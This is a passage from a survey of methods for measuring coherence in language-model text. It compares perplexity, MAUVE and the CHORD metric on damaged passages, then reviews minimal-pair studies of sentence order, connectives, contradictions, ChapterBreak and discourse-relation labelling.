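For the main test, Liu and colleagues chose 500 passages of 100 to 400 words from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit, and damaged them in nine ways. The language model Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote the first four kinds of damage in the table below, and simple rules produced the rest. As a control, Qwen3-30B-A3B also paraphrased up to three sentences per passage. The human reference was a separate set of 3,600 passages. A metric counts as detecting a kind of damage if its response to the damage is reliably stronger than its response to the heaviest paraphrasing.

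These are the scores at the greatest severity, where the first four kinds affect three sentences per passage:

| Change to the passages | Generative perplexity (GPT-2) | MAUVE (GPT-2) | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence contradicts another | 1.1 | 27.6 | 84.3 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 0.8 | 23.1 | 25.6 |
| A fluent sentence that does not follow | 0.5 | 21.0 | 331 |
| An off-topic sentence | 1.8 | 18.9 | 79.7 |
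| Sentences reordered | 7.4 | 24.5 | 358 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 46.9 | 1.1 | 740 |
| Sentences repeated | 62.4 | 56.5 | 857 |
| Sentences from diffusion models | 62.4 | 35.8 | 1150 |
| Sentences from other documents | 35.9 | 44.9 | 1082 |
| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 | 27.3 | 6.0 |

Generative perplexity changed less in response to contradictions and causal reversals than to harmless paraphrase, and both changes were about the size of the ordinary variation between human collections. CHORD's response to contradictions was 14 times its response to paraphrase, and its response to causal reversals was 4 times as large. In one damaged passage, the editor had added "but the moon is made of green cheese" to a sentence about a suicide, yet such sentences changed perplexity by only 0.5 across the collection. Each added word is easy enough to predict from its neighbours, and human passages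 from Reddit and Wikipedia differ so much in perplexity that a few odd sentences make no noticeable difference.

Perplexity detected every kind of damage in the lower half of the table except paraphrase, which it should not detect. Across all levels of severity, it detected 26 of 28 cases of reordered, shuffled, repeated or mixed text, but none of the 12 cases of contradiction, causal reversal, irrelevance or drift.

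The result for repetition needs careful interpretation because Liu and colleagues counted any departure from the perplexity of human text, whether higher or lower. Repeated sentences are easy to predict, so they probably lowered perplexity, and a researcher following the usual rule that lower is better would have read this as an improvement. He and colleagues had found that GPT-2's perplexity fails to penalize repetition, and *Generative Frontiers* also warns that very repetitive text can get competitive scores. The results for shuffled words and reordered sentences are easier to interpret because these changes make text harder to predict.

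The comparison is also uneven because generative perplexity used GPT-2 large, with 774 million parameters, while CHORD used Qwen3.5-27B, which is over 30 times that size and seven years newer. The test therefore shows only that generative perplexity as researchers usually compute it misses contradictions. Perplexity under Qwen3.5-27B might do better.

MAUVE may also have been responding to some trace of the editing itself, since its scores for all five kinds of text that Qwen3-30B-A3B edited were between 18.9 and 27.6, whatever the edit did to the meaning. CHORD could have the same weakness, particularly as its encoder belongs to the same model family as the editor. To check, Liu and colleagues had Mistral-Small-24B, from a different company, make the edits instead. CHORD then detected 11 of the 12 cases, compared with 10 before. It scored 151 for contradiction and 9.5 for paraphrase, so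 the shared model family does not explain its success.

Both editors are still language models, and some of the errors they introduce are artificial. The paper's example of a causal reversal changes "You may opt out at any time" to "You may opt in at any time", which reverses no cause and effect. The control also doesn't settle what CHORD responds to because, unlike a contradiction, a paraphrase leaves a passage's claims unchanged. Part of CHORD's response to contradiction could therefore be a response to unusual content. A fairer control would change the claims consistently, for example by moving Ida Brandt's bakery to another town in every sentence that mentions it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not build a control that matches every change in meaning.

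### The encoder matters more than the distance

MAUVE and CHORD differ in both encoder and distance, so Liu and colleagues tried every combination of four encoders with four distances. CHORD's distance detected only three of the nine kinds of damage with GPT-2's embeddings, while MAUVE's clustering method detected all nine with the prompted Qwen embeddings. The main advantage of the maximum mean discrepancy was that it needed fewer passages. Franca and Tong independently found that the encoder mattered more than the distance when they ranked diffusion models. With the encoder fixed, four distances gave nearly identical rankings, but changing the encoder moved one model from second place to ninth.

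The prompt also matters, if the encoder can use it. Of the 40 damaged collections across all severities, Qwen3.5-27B detected 38 with the coherence prompt and 29 with the last token and no prompt. GPT-2 XL detected only 2 with the same prompt, and in 27 cases it responded more strongly to paraphrase than to damage. A prompt also removed most of the bias towards the end of the text. Liu and colleagues inserted one off-topic sentence into a passage and used the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as encoder. Without a prompt, the response was 16.4 times as strong when the sentence was at the end of the passage as when it was at the start. With a prompt, it was 1.7 times as strong.

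Detecting contradiction and causal reversal generally requires the largest encoders. Qwen3.5-9B missed causal reversal, and so did three modern embedding models that Liu and colleagues tested with the same distance. Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-Small-24B detected all nine kinds. Two small Qwen models also detected all nine, but only after being trained to imitate Gemma-2-27B's embeddings.

Generative perplexity depends on its scorer in a similar way. With GPT-2 large as the scorer, Kornhardt and colleagues found that GPT-2 large's own text scored 7.5, better than the 8.5 for text from the more capable GPT-2 XL. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) reports the same misranking. In a study by He and colleagues, the small and medium versions of GPT-2 also gave better scores to text from models of their own size. CHORD compares text with a human reference, which may protect it from this bias,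 but Liu and colleagues didn't rank text from Qwen models, so this remains untested.

### Agreement with human readers

Pillutla and colleagues asked 214 people to compare continuations by GPT-2 in four sizes, each with two sampling methods. MAUVE's ranking of these eight settings had a correlation of 0.86 with people's ranking of how sensible the text was, compared with 0.74 for generative perplexity. Liu and colleagues reused these judgments and found correlations of 0.98 for CHORD and 0.88 for generative perplexity, both for making sense and for seeming human-like.

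With only eight settings, the differences between these figures are smaller than they look. CHORD ranked 27 of the 28 pairs of settings in the same order as human judgments of whether the text made sense, and generative perplexity ranked 24 that way. The settings differ mostly in general quality, which many metrics can detect. The Fréchet distance between BERT embeddings still had a correlation of 0.93, although it had detected neither contradiction nor causal reversal. Agreement with this ranking is therefore little evidence that a metric can detect contradictions.

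In Liu and colleagues' comparison, MAUVE with GPT-2 embeddings had a correlation of −0.19 with human judgments of whether texts made sense. Kornhardt and colleagues recomputed it on new texts of 1,024 tokens and got 0.76. Liu and colleagues had used the 256-token texts that the annotators saw, with about 600 per setting, compared with 5,000 in Pillutla and colleagues' study. Kornhardt and colleagues also found that MAUVE's score for one fixed model was still changing at 5,000 samples, so a MAUVE score is hard to interpret without knowing the text length and sample size.

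Liu and colleagues found a clearer case against generative perplexity in text from LangFlow, a diffusion-type model. The text had a generative perplexity of 18.98, close to the 18.94 of human text, but one sample was a loop of photo captions repeating "Arsenal" and "REUTERS". Two annotators compared ten pairs of texts and preferred the human one in 95 per cent of their judgments. LangFlow's unstandardised CHORD distance was 0.526, against 0.0017 for human text.

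### Asking the model directly

If Qwen3.5-27B's hidden state can reflect a contradiction, a researcher could simply prompt the model to rate each passage's coherence. Liu and colleagues tried this by asking for a score from 0 to 10 and by using G-Eval, a published procedure that averages ratings from 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it.

| Method, all with Qwen3.5-27B | Contradiction | Causal reversal | Paraphrase |
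|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 16.2 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| G-Eval | 9.9 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| CHORD | 84.3 | 25.6 | 6.0 |

Both judges detected all nine kinds of damage. CHORD's scores changed more in response to damage, but they also changed under paraphrase, which barely affected the judges' scores. A judge also rates each passage separately, so a researcher can go straight to the worst ones. These results therefore give no strong reason to prefer CHORD to a judge built on the same model for finding contradictions in short passages, though long stories are a harder test for judges.

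CHORD's main advantage is that it also measures variety. Franca and Tong point out that any metric that scores texts one at a time can, like generative perplexity, give a good score to a generator that repeats a single text. Ratings by one of their judges, Nemotron, did rise as the variety of the generated text fell. Nemotron's ranking of 12 generators had a correlation of 0.67 with a human ranking, but the ranking by another judge, MiniMax-M3, had almost none. The human ranking came from 35-word excerpts, which are far too short to show whether a text holds together. On these excerpts, people rated two diffusion models above real web text.

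### Rare errors and long documents

In Liu and colleagues' main test, every passage in a damaged collection had the damage. A real generator contradicts itself in only some of its texts, and the mathematics of CHORD's distance makes this important. If a share $p$ of a collection comes from a damaged source $Q$ and the rest matches the human text $P$, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\big((1-p)P + pQ,\; P\big) = p^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(Q, P)$$

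so a tenth as many damaged passages produce a hundredth of the squared distance. A side experiment in the same paper follows this rule closely. Liu and colleagues replaced some of the safe answers in a collection of 1,000 with unsafe ones, and changed the prompt to ask about harm. Compared with safe replacements, the extra response was 238 when half the answers were unsafe, 63 at a quarter, 10 at a tenth and 2.3 at a twentieth.

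Under this rule, the score of 84.3 for contradiction would fall to about 5 if a quarter of the passages contained contradictions and to about 0.8 if a tenth did. Both are below the 6.0 for harmless paraphrase. A judge's average rating falls only in proportion to the share of passages with errors, so CHORD's lead over the judges would shrink as errors became rarer. Larger collections would help, but they also increase the response to paraphrase.

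The passages were also short. In the damage test, CHORD was given at most 512 tokens of each, so the test did not include inconsistencies between chapters, such as a heroine's name changing. The comparisons of generators went up to 1,024 tokens, and the ranking of human text, GPT-2 and diffusion models was the same at every length. The largest generator was GPT-2 XL, so the comparisons don't cover models that can write a whole book.

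Researchers can't use a high CHORD score to locate a fault. Liu and colleagues call the metric "coherence-aware" because its embeddings retain properties of the text besides coherence, so a collection may score badly for its contradictions, its narrow range of topics or its unusual style. Latent perplexity is cruder, but a researcher can trace a bad score to a particular step, such as the second census section in GPT-2's article on Toledo Township.

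## Controlled comparisons of coherent and incoherent text

A CHORD score combines many kinds of fault, so researchers who want to test for one at a time introduce it themselves. They damage a coherent text in a known way and check whether a language model assigns a higher probability to the original or the damaged version. Two texts that differ only in the feature under test, only one of which is acceptable, form a *minimal pair*.

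The method uses the same token probabilities as perplexity. Suppose a model reads the passage about Ida Brandt and, in the sentence about the loan, gives "him" a probability of 0.6 and the wrong "her" 0.01, but predicts all the other tokens equally well in both versions. Over 60 tokens, the wrong pronoun raises perplexity by about 7 per cent. Two ordinary passages by different writers can easily differ by more than that, so the damaged passage would not stand out. In a side-by-side comparison, the probabilities of the other 59 tokens cancel out, and the version with the right pronoun is 60 times as probable as the other. Researchers usually repeat this over many pairs and report the share in which the model gave the damaged version the lower probability, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

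### Shuffled sentences

The oldest test of this kind for discourse changes only the order of the sentences. It goes back to Barzilay and Lapata (2008), whose *Modeling Local Coherence* represented a text as an *entity grid*, a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each person or thing. In the passage about Ida Brandt, Ida's column has entries in the first, second, fourth and sixth sentences. Their program learned which patterns of appearance are typical of well-ordered text. Later researchers mostly used articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. *Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (2020), for example, shuffled each article in 20 random ways and also reversed it.

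A shuffled copy has the same words as the original, so neither word frequency nor topic can explain a model's preference. Liu and colleagues confirmed that a comparison based on word counts alone shows almost no difference, however heavily the sentences are shuffled.

The shuffle test has other weaknesses. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa to tell shuffled *Wall Street Journal* articles from real ones. It reached a record accuracy of 97.8 per cent after less than ten minutes of training. The researchers suspected that the model had mostly learned to recognize shuffled text, which would not help it judge an unshuffled but badly organized article.

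Laban and colleagues proposed testing only models that had never trained on shuffled text, by comparing the probabilities they assign to the original and shuffled versions. The medium GPT-2, with 345 million parameters, gave the original a higher probability for 91 per cent of *Wall Street Journal* articles, 99 per cent of legislative bills and 89 per cent of Reddit stories. Laban and colleagues conclude that larger models do better, but GPT-2 large scored only 73 per cent on the *Journal* articles.

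They then made the test harder by shuffling blocks of consecutive sentences. They cut documents to 20 sentences, so shuffling blocks of five breaks at most three of the 19 links between neighbouring sentences.

| Sentences per block | People, *Journal* | GPT-2 medium, *Journal* | GPT-2 medium, bills | GPT-2 medium, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 95.3% | 98.7% | 89.5% |
| 3 | 93.0% | 89.5% | 96.9% | 66.1% |
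| 5 | 94.0% | 85.3% | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The paper gives both 95.3 per cent and the 91 per cent above for the same test. The abstract contrasts people at about 95 per cent with a model that falls from 94 to 78 per cent. That overstates the gap, because the model's figure averages all three kinds of text and people judged only the *Journal*. On the *Journal*, the model trailed people by about nine points at the largest block size. On Reddit, the model was close to guessing, but nobody measured how well people do there.

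### GPT-2 on six kinds of damage

Shuffling a text's sentences can separate pronouns from their antecedents, put effects before their causes, and make connectives join the wrong sentences, all at once. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen, 2021) uses separate tests to find which of these problems a model is sensitive to. It divides each text into regions and compares the average surprisal of one region, in bits, between the coherent and incoherent versions. The paper tests the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and DialoGPT, which is GPT-2 with further training on Reddit conversations. The DialoGPT model is three times the size of the GPT-2 model, so the two columns below aren't a controlled comparison.

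| Test | GPT-2 | DialoGPT | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, all sentences shuffled | 86% | 78% | 1,871 |
| Stories, shuffled context before the same last sentence | 50% | 44% | 1,871 |
| Dialogues, all turns shuffled | 96% | 86% | 967 |
| Dialogues, shuffled context before the same last turn | 72% | 55% | 967 |
| Right or wrong story ending | 61% | 57% | 1,871 |
| Winograd items, whole text | 53% | 55% | 273 |
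| Winograd items, words after the noun only | 59% | 57% | 273 |
| Pronoun or repeated noun | 42–56% | 36–51% | 68–512 |
| Speaker contradicts self | – | 59% | 4,041 |

Beyer and colleagues tested GPT-2 on five-sentence stories. In one, the narrator joins friends at a club, dances terribly and breaks someone's toe, and is asked to stay home the next weekend. GPT-2 usually assigned a lower probability to a whole story when its sentences were shuffled. But when the researchers shuffled only the first four sentences, GPT-2 assigned the fifth a higher probability after the original order only about half the time.

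The test's design may partly explain this result. Beyer and colleagues found that the last sentence sometimes still followed naturally after shuffling. In the shuffled club story, the broken toe comes before the friends' love of dancing, and being asked to stay home makes sense after either. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* found that two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, do benefit from the order of earlier text, but that study scrambled every token, which disrupts the text far more than moving whole sentences.

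The story-ending test keeps the sentence order but replaces the last sentence with an implausible one, in which the friends keep inviting the narrator because the narrator is so much fun. GPT-2 scored 61 per cent, about the same as the systems in the 2016 paper that introduced the endings. The two endings use different words, so a model can also prefer one because its words are more common.

Winograd items show how the probability of individual nouns can distort a comparison. In one item, the city councilmen refuse the demonstrators a permit because someone feared violence, and the test replaces "someone" with either "the city councilmen" or "the demonstrators". Scored on the whole text, GPT-2 got 53 per cent of the 273 items right, which is within the range expected from chance. Scoring only the words that are identical in both versions, here "feared violence", removes the difference in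 how probable the two nouns are, and accuracy rose to 59 per cent.

### Repeating a noun

The re-mention test comes closest to measuring coreference. Beyer and colleagues took passages in which a pronoun refers to something in the previous sentence and replaced the pronoun with the full phrase. For example, after a sentence about a man at the top of a ladder, they changed "you can't see him yet" to "you can't see the man at the top of the ladder yet". A reader who knows who "him" is will find the second version clumsy. GPT-2 preferred the pronoun in 53 per cent of passages from the *Journal*, 56 per cent from a second news collection, 47 per cent of dialogues and 42 per cent of fiction. DialoGPT did no better on any of the four.

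Beyer and colleagues had predicted that the models would be insensitive to the choice of expression, and conclude that they fail to pick up the stronger link that a pronoun makes. The use of an average makes this hard to accept at face value. A repeated phrase is long, and the model can copy most of it from the sentence before. With invented surprisals in bits, counting each word as one token:

| Version | Total surprisal | Words | Average |
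|---|---|---|---|
| you can't see him yet | 20 | 5 | 4.0 |
| you can't see the man at the top of the ladder yet | 28 | 12 | 2.3 |

The model in this example assigns the pronoun version 256 times the probability of the repetition, yet the test would still record a preference for the repetition. Total surprisal has the opposite bias and favours shorter texts. A fairer test would score only the word "yet", or keep the two versions the same length. The figures of 42 to 56 per cent are therefore weak evidence about coreference in either direction. Repeating a noun is also at most a matter of style, unlike using the wrong pronoun, which is an error.

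### Swapping a connective

Beyer and colleagues tested models on connectives using transcripts of European Parliament debates in which annotators had labelled the sense of words such as "since", "as", "though" and "however". They replaced each connective with another from the same list and scored the text that followed, which was identical in both versions. In *Which course?*, which describes a university course on discourse, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call connectives the discourse feature best suited to minimal pairs.

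The table gives GPT-2's scores for five of the 22 connective senses, averaged over the six possible replacements.

| Original connective | Average | Lowest score | Replacement with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| since (time) | 96% | 94% | though |
| as (time) | 92% | 81% | while |
| since (cause) | 78% | 61% | although |
| though (concession) | 77% | 43% | although |
| as (cause) | 61% | 28% | since |

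(The paper's text gives 66 and 52 per cent for causal "since" and "as". Those figures match a division by seven, but there are only six replacements.)

Some of the lowest scores come from swaps that leave the text coherent, so the model has no incoherence to detect. "Since" can mean the same as causal "as", and "although" the same as "though". Excluding the swap to "since", the average score for causal "as" is 68 per cent. The 44 per cent score for replacing causal "as" with "although" is worrying, because that swap turns a reason into an obstacle, yet GPT-2 predicted the continuation better after the swap slightly more often than not. However, causal "as" is rare in the collection. Its scores are all multiples of 4 per cent, which fits a sample of only 25 examples.

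Many of the high scores may come from detecting grammatical errors. One published pair replaces "also outraged, however, at" with "also outraged, since, at", which is ungrammatical. GPT-2's highest average for any sense, 99 per cent, is for "as" used as a preposition, where almost any replacement would break the syntax. A model could do well on such pairs without representing any relation between the two pieces of text.

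### Contradicting oneself

The last test applies only to DialoGPT, because GPT-2 does not model changes of speaker. Beyer and colleagues took pairs of contradictory sentences, such as "i am a nurse" and "i am a kindergarten teacher". In one version a separator between them marks a new speaker, and in the other the same person says both. The second sentence should have higher surprisal when one person says both, and it did in 59 per cent of cases.

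Some pairs turned out not to be contradictions. For example, a kindergarten teacher can also have nursing skills that are useful when volunteering. The separator is also a problem because many Reddit comments are short. A model trained on them may expect the speaker to change after one sentence, and would then find any second sentence by the same speaker surprising. The test has no set of compatible sentences to measure this effect, so even the modest 59 per cent may be partly due to it.

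### Choosing the next chapter

All of these texts are short, but *CHAPTERBREAK* (Sun, Thai and Iyyer, 2022) tests models on longer passages from books. A model receives up to 8,000 tokens of a story, ending at a chapter break, and six candidate openings of 128 tokens each. One is the real start of the next chapter and the other five open later chapters of the same book, so they often have the same characters. The model's answer is the opening it gives the highest probability, and guessing would be right 17 per cent of the time. The examples come from 241 chapter breaks in old books and 7,355 in fan fiction.

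The test can require a model to remember details from thousands of words earlier. In Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five*, one chapter ends as Billy Pilgrim travels from 1944 to 1967, and the correct opening of the next chapter mentions that he is forty-four. Much earlier, a licence plate shows the date as 1967 and the narrator works out Billy's age. Sun and colleagues examined 300 of the fan-fiction chapter breaks and found that 68 per cent changed the location and 36 per cent changed the character in focus.

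| Model | Longest input (tokens) | Perplexity of the true opening, books | Accuracy, books | Accuracy, fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Transformer | 8,000 | 76.8 | 25% | 24% |
| Routing Transformer | 8,000 | 72.3 | 22% | 24% |
| BigBird | 4,000 | 56.2 | 27% | 26% |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 1,000 | 78.2 | 23% | 24% |
| GPT-3 | 2,000 | – | 36% | 28% |
| SuffixLM | 10,000 | – | 52% | 41% |

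The first three models were built for long texts but did about as well as a GPT-2 that could read only the last 1,000 tokens. GPT-3 did better, but its cost limited Sun and colleagues to 200 examples in all, so its two scores could easily be several points off. They trained SuffixLM, a model with 87 million parameters, to pick out the next segment of a story. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, by 16 points on books and 13 on fan fiction.

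Sun and colleagues note that GPT-2 was more accurate on books than the Routing Transformer despite its higher perplexity. That difference is one percentage point, or two or three of the 241 chapter breaks, so it shows very little. Stronger evidence is that the four models' accuracies are hardly distinguishable although their perplexities range from 56 to 78. In *Augmenting Language Models with Long-Term Memory* (2023), by contrast, the two measures improved together, though by very different amounts. Giving a GPT-2-style model an external memory raised its accuracy on the fan fiction from 18.4 to 40.5 per cent but lowered its perplexity on a separate set of books by only 6 to 8 per cent.

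Nobody knows how well people would do on this test. Sun and colleagues call SuffixLM an upper bound, but a better model could beat it. They did not test people because each item requires close reading of a long stretch of fiction, and they could not be sure that paid workers would do that. Fiction writers also like to surprise their readers, so some items may have no discoverable answer. *Beyond Prompts* (2024), a chatbot benchmark that reuses ChapterBreak, reports that its team tried the items and found some nearly impossible because the story jumps to another character, place or time with no clue in the text. The benchmark kept only four examples. GPT-3's 28 per cent on fan fiction was dismal if attentive readers would score 95 per cent, but if they would score 45, SuffixLM was already close to the limit.

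### Illusions of coherence

People sometimes miss incoherence in a text. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models are fooled in the same way, using Dutch stories from psycholinguistic experiments on when people miss it. In one story, Megan is hungry and finds a bowl of fruit. The next sentence has four versions, which differ in what Megan eats and what she does not eat. Every version then continues with Megan *again* eating an apple the following morning, which is coherent only if she ate an apple before. Each version has a two-part code. The first part records whether what she ate matches (MA) or mismatches (MI) the apple, and the second part records the same for what she did not eat.

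| Version | Megan ate | Megan did not eat | "Again ate an apple" | Surprisal of "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAMA | a yellow apple | a green apple | coherent | lowest |
| MAMI | a yellow apple | a green pear | coherent | second lowest |
| MIMA | a yellow pear | a green apple | incoherent | second highest |
| MIMI | a yellow pear | a green pear | incoherent | highest |

MIMA is the *coherence illusion* version. Megan never ate an apple, but the mention of one makes the ending seem right, and people read it faster than MIMI. All ten models that Takmaz and colleagues tested, from small Dutch GPT-2 models to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, ranked the four versions in the same order of surprisal, and the differences between versions were significant.

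Much of this order could come from repetition alone. A model that only raised the probability of words it had already seen would give MAMA, with two earlier mentions of an apple, the lowest surprisal and MIMI, with none, the highest. Comparing MAMI with MIMA is more informative because each has one earlier mention. The mention in MIMA is more recent, so simple copying should favour MIMA if it favoured either, but surprisal was lower for the coherent MAMI. The models were therefore sensitive to whether Megan had eaten the apple, as well as to whether the story had mentioned one. The same order held in a second set of stories with two characters. In a third set, built on "too" instead of "again", the Dutch-only models gave MAMI and MIMA similar surprisals, so the sensitivity doesn't extend to every word of this kind.

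Takmaz and colleagues also compared surprisal with eye-tracking records of people reading the "again" stories. For the two models they checked, with 125 million and 7 billion parameters, higher surprisal at the critical words went with longer fixations, including the first fixation. This is modest evidence that the same places are hard for the models and the readers. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that some language model can be found to fit any pattern of reading difficulty, so a fit proves little unless researchers have independent grounds for choosing the model. A good fit also isn't a sign of better language skills. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022), in *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, found that all four sizes of GPT-2 predicted English reading times better when given only the preceding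 word than when given the whole sentence up to that point.

To find what produced the illusion inside the models, Takmaz and colleagues looked at *attention heads*, the components of a transformer that set how much each token draws on each earlier one. In a Dutch GPT-2, they switched off the 25 heads whose attention at "again" differed most between MIMA and MIMI. Surprisal changed for every version except MIMI. Switching off the same heads had a similar effect on the stories with two characters, but affected all four versions of the "too" stories. Takmaz and colleagues conclude that these heads probably track what "again" refers to, including when it misleads. But MIMI is also the only version with no earlier apple, so heads that simply look for an earlier copy of the word could produce the same result.

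They also trained a simple classifier to identify the version of a story from the model's hidden state. It was right 71.88 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing, and most of its mistakes confused the coherent versions with the illusion. The test set held only about 30 texts, and the figure is the classifier's best accuracy on those texts during training, so it is probably slightly too high.

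### Where the older scores stand

The 2021 scores are for two small models, and Beyer and colleagues presented them mainly to show that the method works. The closest recent test, *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025), uses 25 pairs of short stories, 18 from a reading experiment and seven written with Claude's help. Both stories in a pair contain the same target sentence, but an earlier passage fits that sentence in one story and conflicts with it in the other. For example, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both stories, but in one of them she is a vegetarian.

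All six models, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, gave the target sentence a higher average perplexity in the contradictory stories than in the coherent ones. Perplexity separated the two kinds of story with 69 to 88 per cent accuracy. This is higher than GPT-2's 61 per cent on story endings, but the stories differ and 25 pairs is a small sample.

The models did worse when the researchers asked them whether a story was coherent, with accuracies between 52 and 77 per cent. On a scale of 1 to 7, Qwen2.5-7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the contradictory ones 6.61. Llama-3.1-70B did best, with 6.47 and 4.61. Two models that reason before answering did no better overall, and sometimes reported contradictions in harmless details. The comparison isn't quite even, because the perplexity method needs someone to point out the sentence where the contradiction occurs,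 while the question covers the whole story. Newer models may answer better. Qwen3.5-27B, which Liu and colleagues used as a judge in 2026, gave clearly lower ratings to passages with planted contradictions.

The perplexity gap was larger for events that clash with a setting than for behaviour that clashes with a character's traits. De Langis and colleagues suspect that the models rely more on general knowledge of the world than on what the story says about its characters. They say human readers show no such difference, but their only evidence is that people took about the same time to read both kinds of target sentence, roughly 1.9 to 2.0 seconds. They had too little data to test whether contradictions slowed readers more for one kind than for the other.

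Models have improved unevenly at handling connectives. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) tested 17 models on what they could infer about made-up things from a connective, and most were clearly above chance for causes and conditions but weak on concessions such as "even though". The 40.5 per cent scored on ChapterBreak in 2023 was a record at the time, and there seem to be no published scores of this kind for the large models of 2025 and 2026.

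Outside researchers may never be able to score the strongest current models this way, because the method requires the probability of every token in a given text, and companies don't generally provide that for their leading models. De Langis and colleagues tested only open models because they also needed hidden states. The scores from the early 2020s therefore help show what the method can detect, but they are a poor guide to what a leading model of late 2026 can do.

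### Rarity, repetition and surprise

A model can find a text improbable for reasons unrelated to coherence. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, worked out the consequences for grammar. In their account, a writer first has a message $m$ and then expresses it, either grammatically ($g=1$) or with an error ($g=0$). The probability of a string $s$ is

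$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

The last term is the probability that anyone would want to express that message, and it can affect a string's probability more than grammar does. GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", because people rarely write about several moons. Comparing probabilities is therefore a fair test of grammar only when both strings express nearly the same message. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested this account's predictions on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs.

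Coherence tests can rarely meet that condition. A story in which the friends stop inviting the narrator and one in which they keep doing so express different messages, and one may simply be the more common event. The best remedy is to keep the scored words fixed and change only what comes before them, as the "again" stories and the stories about Mary do. For a target sentence $t$ and two contexts $c_1$ and $c_2$,

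$$\log\frac{p(t\mid c_1)}{p(t\mid c_2)} = \log\frac{p(t\mid c_1)}{p(t)} - \log\frac{p(t\mid c_2)}{p(t)}$$

The sentence's own probability $p(t)$ cancels, so it no longer matters how rare "cheeseburger" is. This doesn't happen in ChapterBreak, because its six openings are different texts, and an opening in common words has an advantage whatever came before it. Dividing each opening's probability by its probability without the story would reduce the problem.

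Keeping the target the same doesn't remove the effects of repetition, as the apples example shows, or of loose association. The word "vegetarian" makes "cheeseburger" less likely even in a list of unrelated words. A fixed target also doesn't separate incoherent text from text that is merely unexpected. De Langis and colleagues raise this objection to their own study, since a plot twist can be surprising and still make sense. Their stories include no coherent surprises to compare with the contradictions. Tests of grammar have a similar problem. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), most models assigned about the same surprisal to ungrammatical sentences as to grammatical ones that were odd in context. High surprisal in such a test is evidence that something is unusual, but researchers have to design the test to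 rule out other explanations.

### Preferring a good text and writing one

A model that passes these tests might still write badly, because each test compares the right text with only one or a few alternatives. Suppose a story has one right ending and 1,000 wrong ones, and a model gives the right ending ten times the probability of each wrong one. The model would get a perfect score on a test of story endings. But the wrong endings are together 100 times as probable as the right one, so a model that samples its ending will write the right one about 1 per cent of the time. Always choosing the most probable ending would solve the problem here, but a model writes one token at a time and doesn't compare complete endings.

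The smallest version of GPT-2 usually preferred real stories to shuffled ones, but when Deng and colleagues had a model of that size write Wikipedia articles without titles, the order of sections was less plausible than in real articles. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025) reports a similar problem in newer models trained on the actual next chapters of books. The chapters these models wrote often broke down into repeated and unrelated text, and the researchers had to cut off the ends before judging them.

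## Discourse relations with and without connectives

Surprisal tests can show that a model assigns a lower probability to a wrong connective than to the right one, as GPT-2 often did when Beyer and colleagues swapped "since" for "though", but not whether the model can interpret the connective. Researchers test this by prompting a model to label the relation between two pieces of text, such as cause or contrast. Comparing its labels with and without the connective ought to show how much it depends on the connective, but deleting a connective can also change the relation.

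### How annotators label a relation

The Penn Discourse Treebank treats a relation as a link between two *arguments*, the pieces of text that the connective joins. Annotators give each relation a *sense* from a hierarchy with four classes at the top. These are six of the senses, with invented examples:

| Class | Sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency | Cause | Ida borrowed money *because* the oven had failed. |
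| Comparison | Concession | *Although* the oven had failed, the shop stayed open. |
| Comparison | Contrast | Ida liked rye bread, *but* Niels liked white. |
| Temporal | Asynchronous | The bread won a prize *before* the shop closed. |
| Expansion | Conjunction | Ida baked the bread *and* Niels kept the accounts. |
| Expansion | Instantiation | The first year was hard. *For example*, the oven failed. |

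In a concession, one argument denies an expectation that the other raises, as when a bakery without an oven, which would normally close, stays open. A contrast only points out a difference between two things. A third level of the hierarchy adds detail, such as whether a causal relation gives a reason ("because") or a result ("so"). Implicit relations get the same labels.

Other annotation schemes use different labels, and some link all the parts of a document into a tree or graph. The organizers of DISRPT 2025, a competition in discourse analysis, mapped more than 300 relation types from six schemes onto a single list of 17. Several recent tests use that list.

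### Why implicit relations are harder

A connective is often enough to identify the discourse relation. Pitler and Nenkova showed in 2009 that a classifier using only the connective could label explicit relations with over 90 per cent accuracy. Without a connective, a model has to infer the relation from the content of the two arguments, which often takes knowledge of the world.

*Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (2025) reports that a parser based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, correctly classified 89.6 per cent of explicit relations and 67.8 per cent of implicit ones. The two test sets contain different relations, and writers don't leave out connectives at random, so the 22-point gap combines the effect of the missing connective with that of any other differences between the sets.

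Connectives also complicate comparisons between languages. The system described in *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) correctly labelled 96.7 per cent of relations in a Thai corpus, where most relations have an explicit connective, and 59.4 per cent in Nigerian Pidgin, where fewer do. But the Thai corpus also uses only 12 of the 17 labels, which leaves fewer wrong labels to choose from.

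### Deleting the connective

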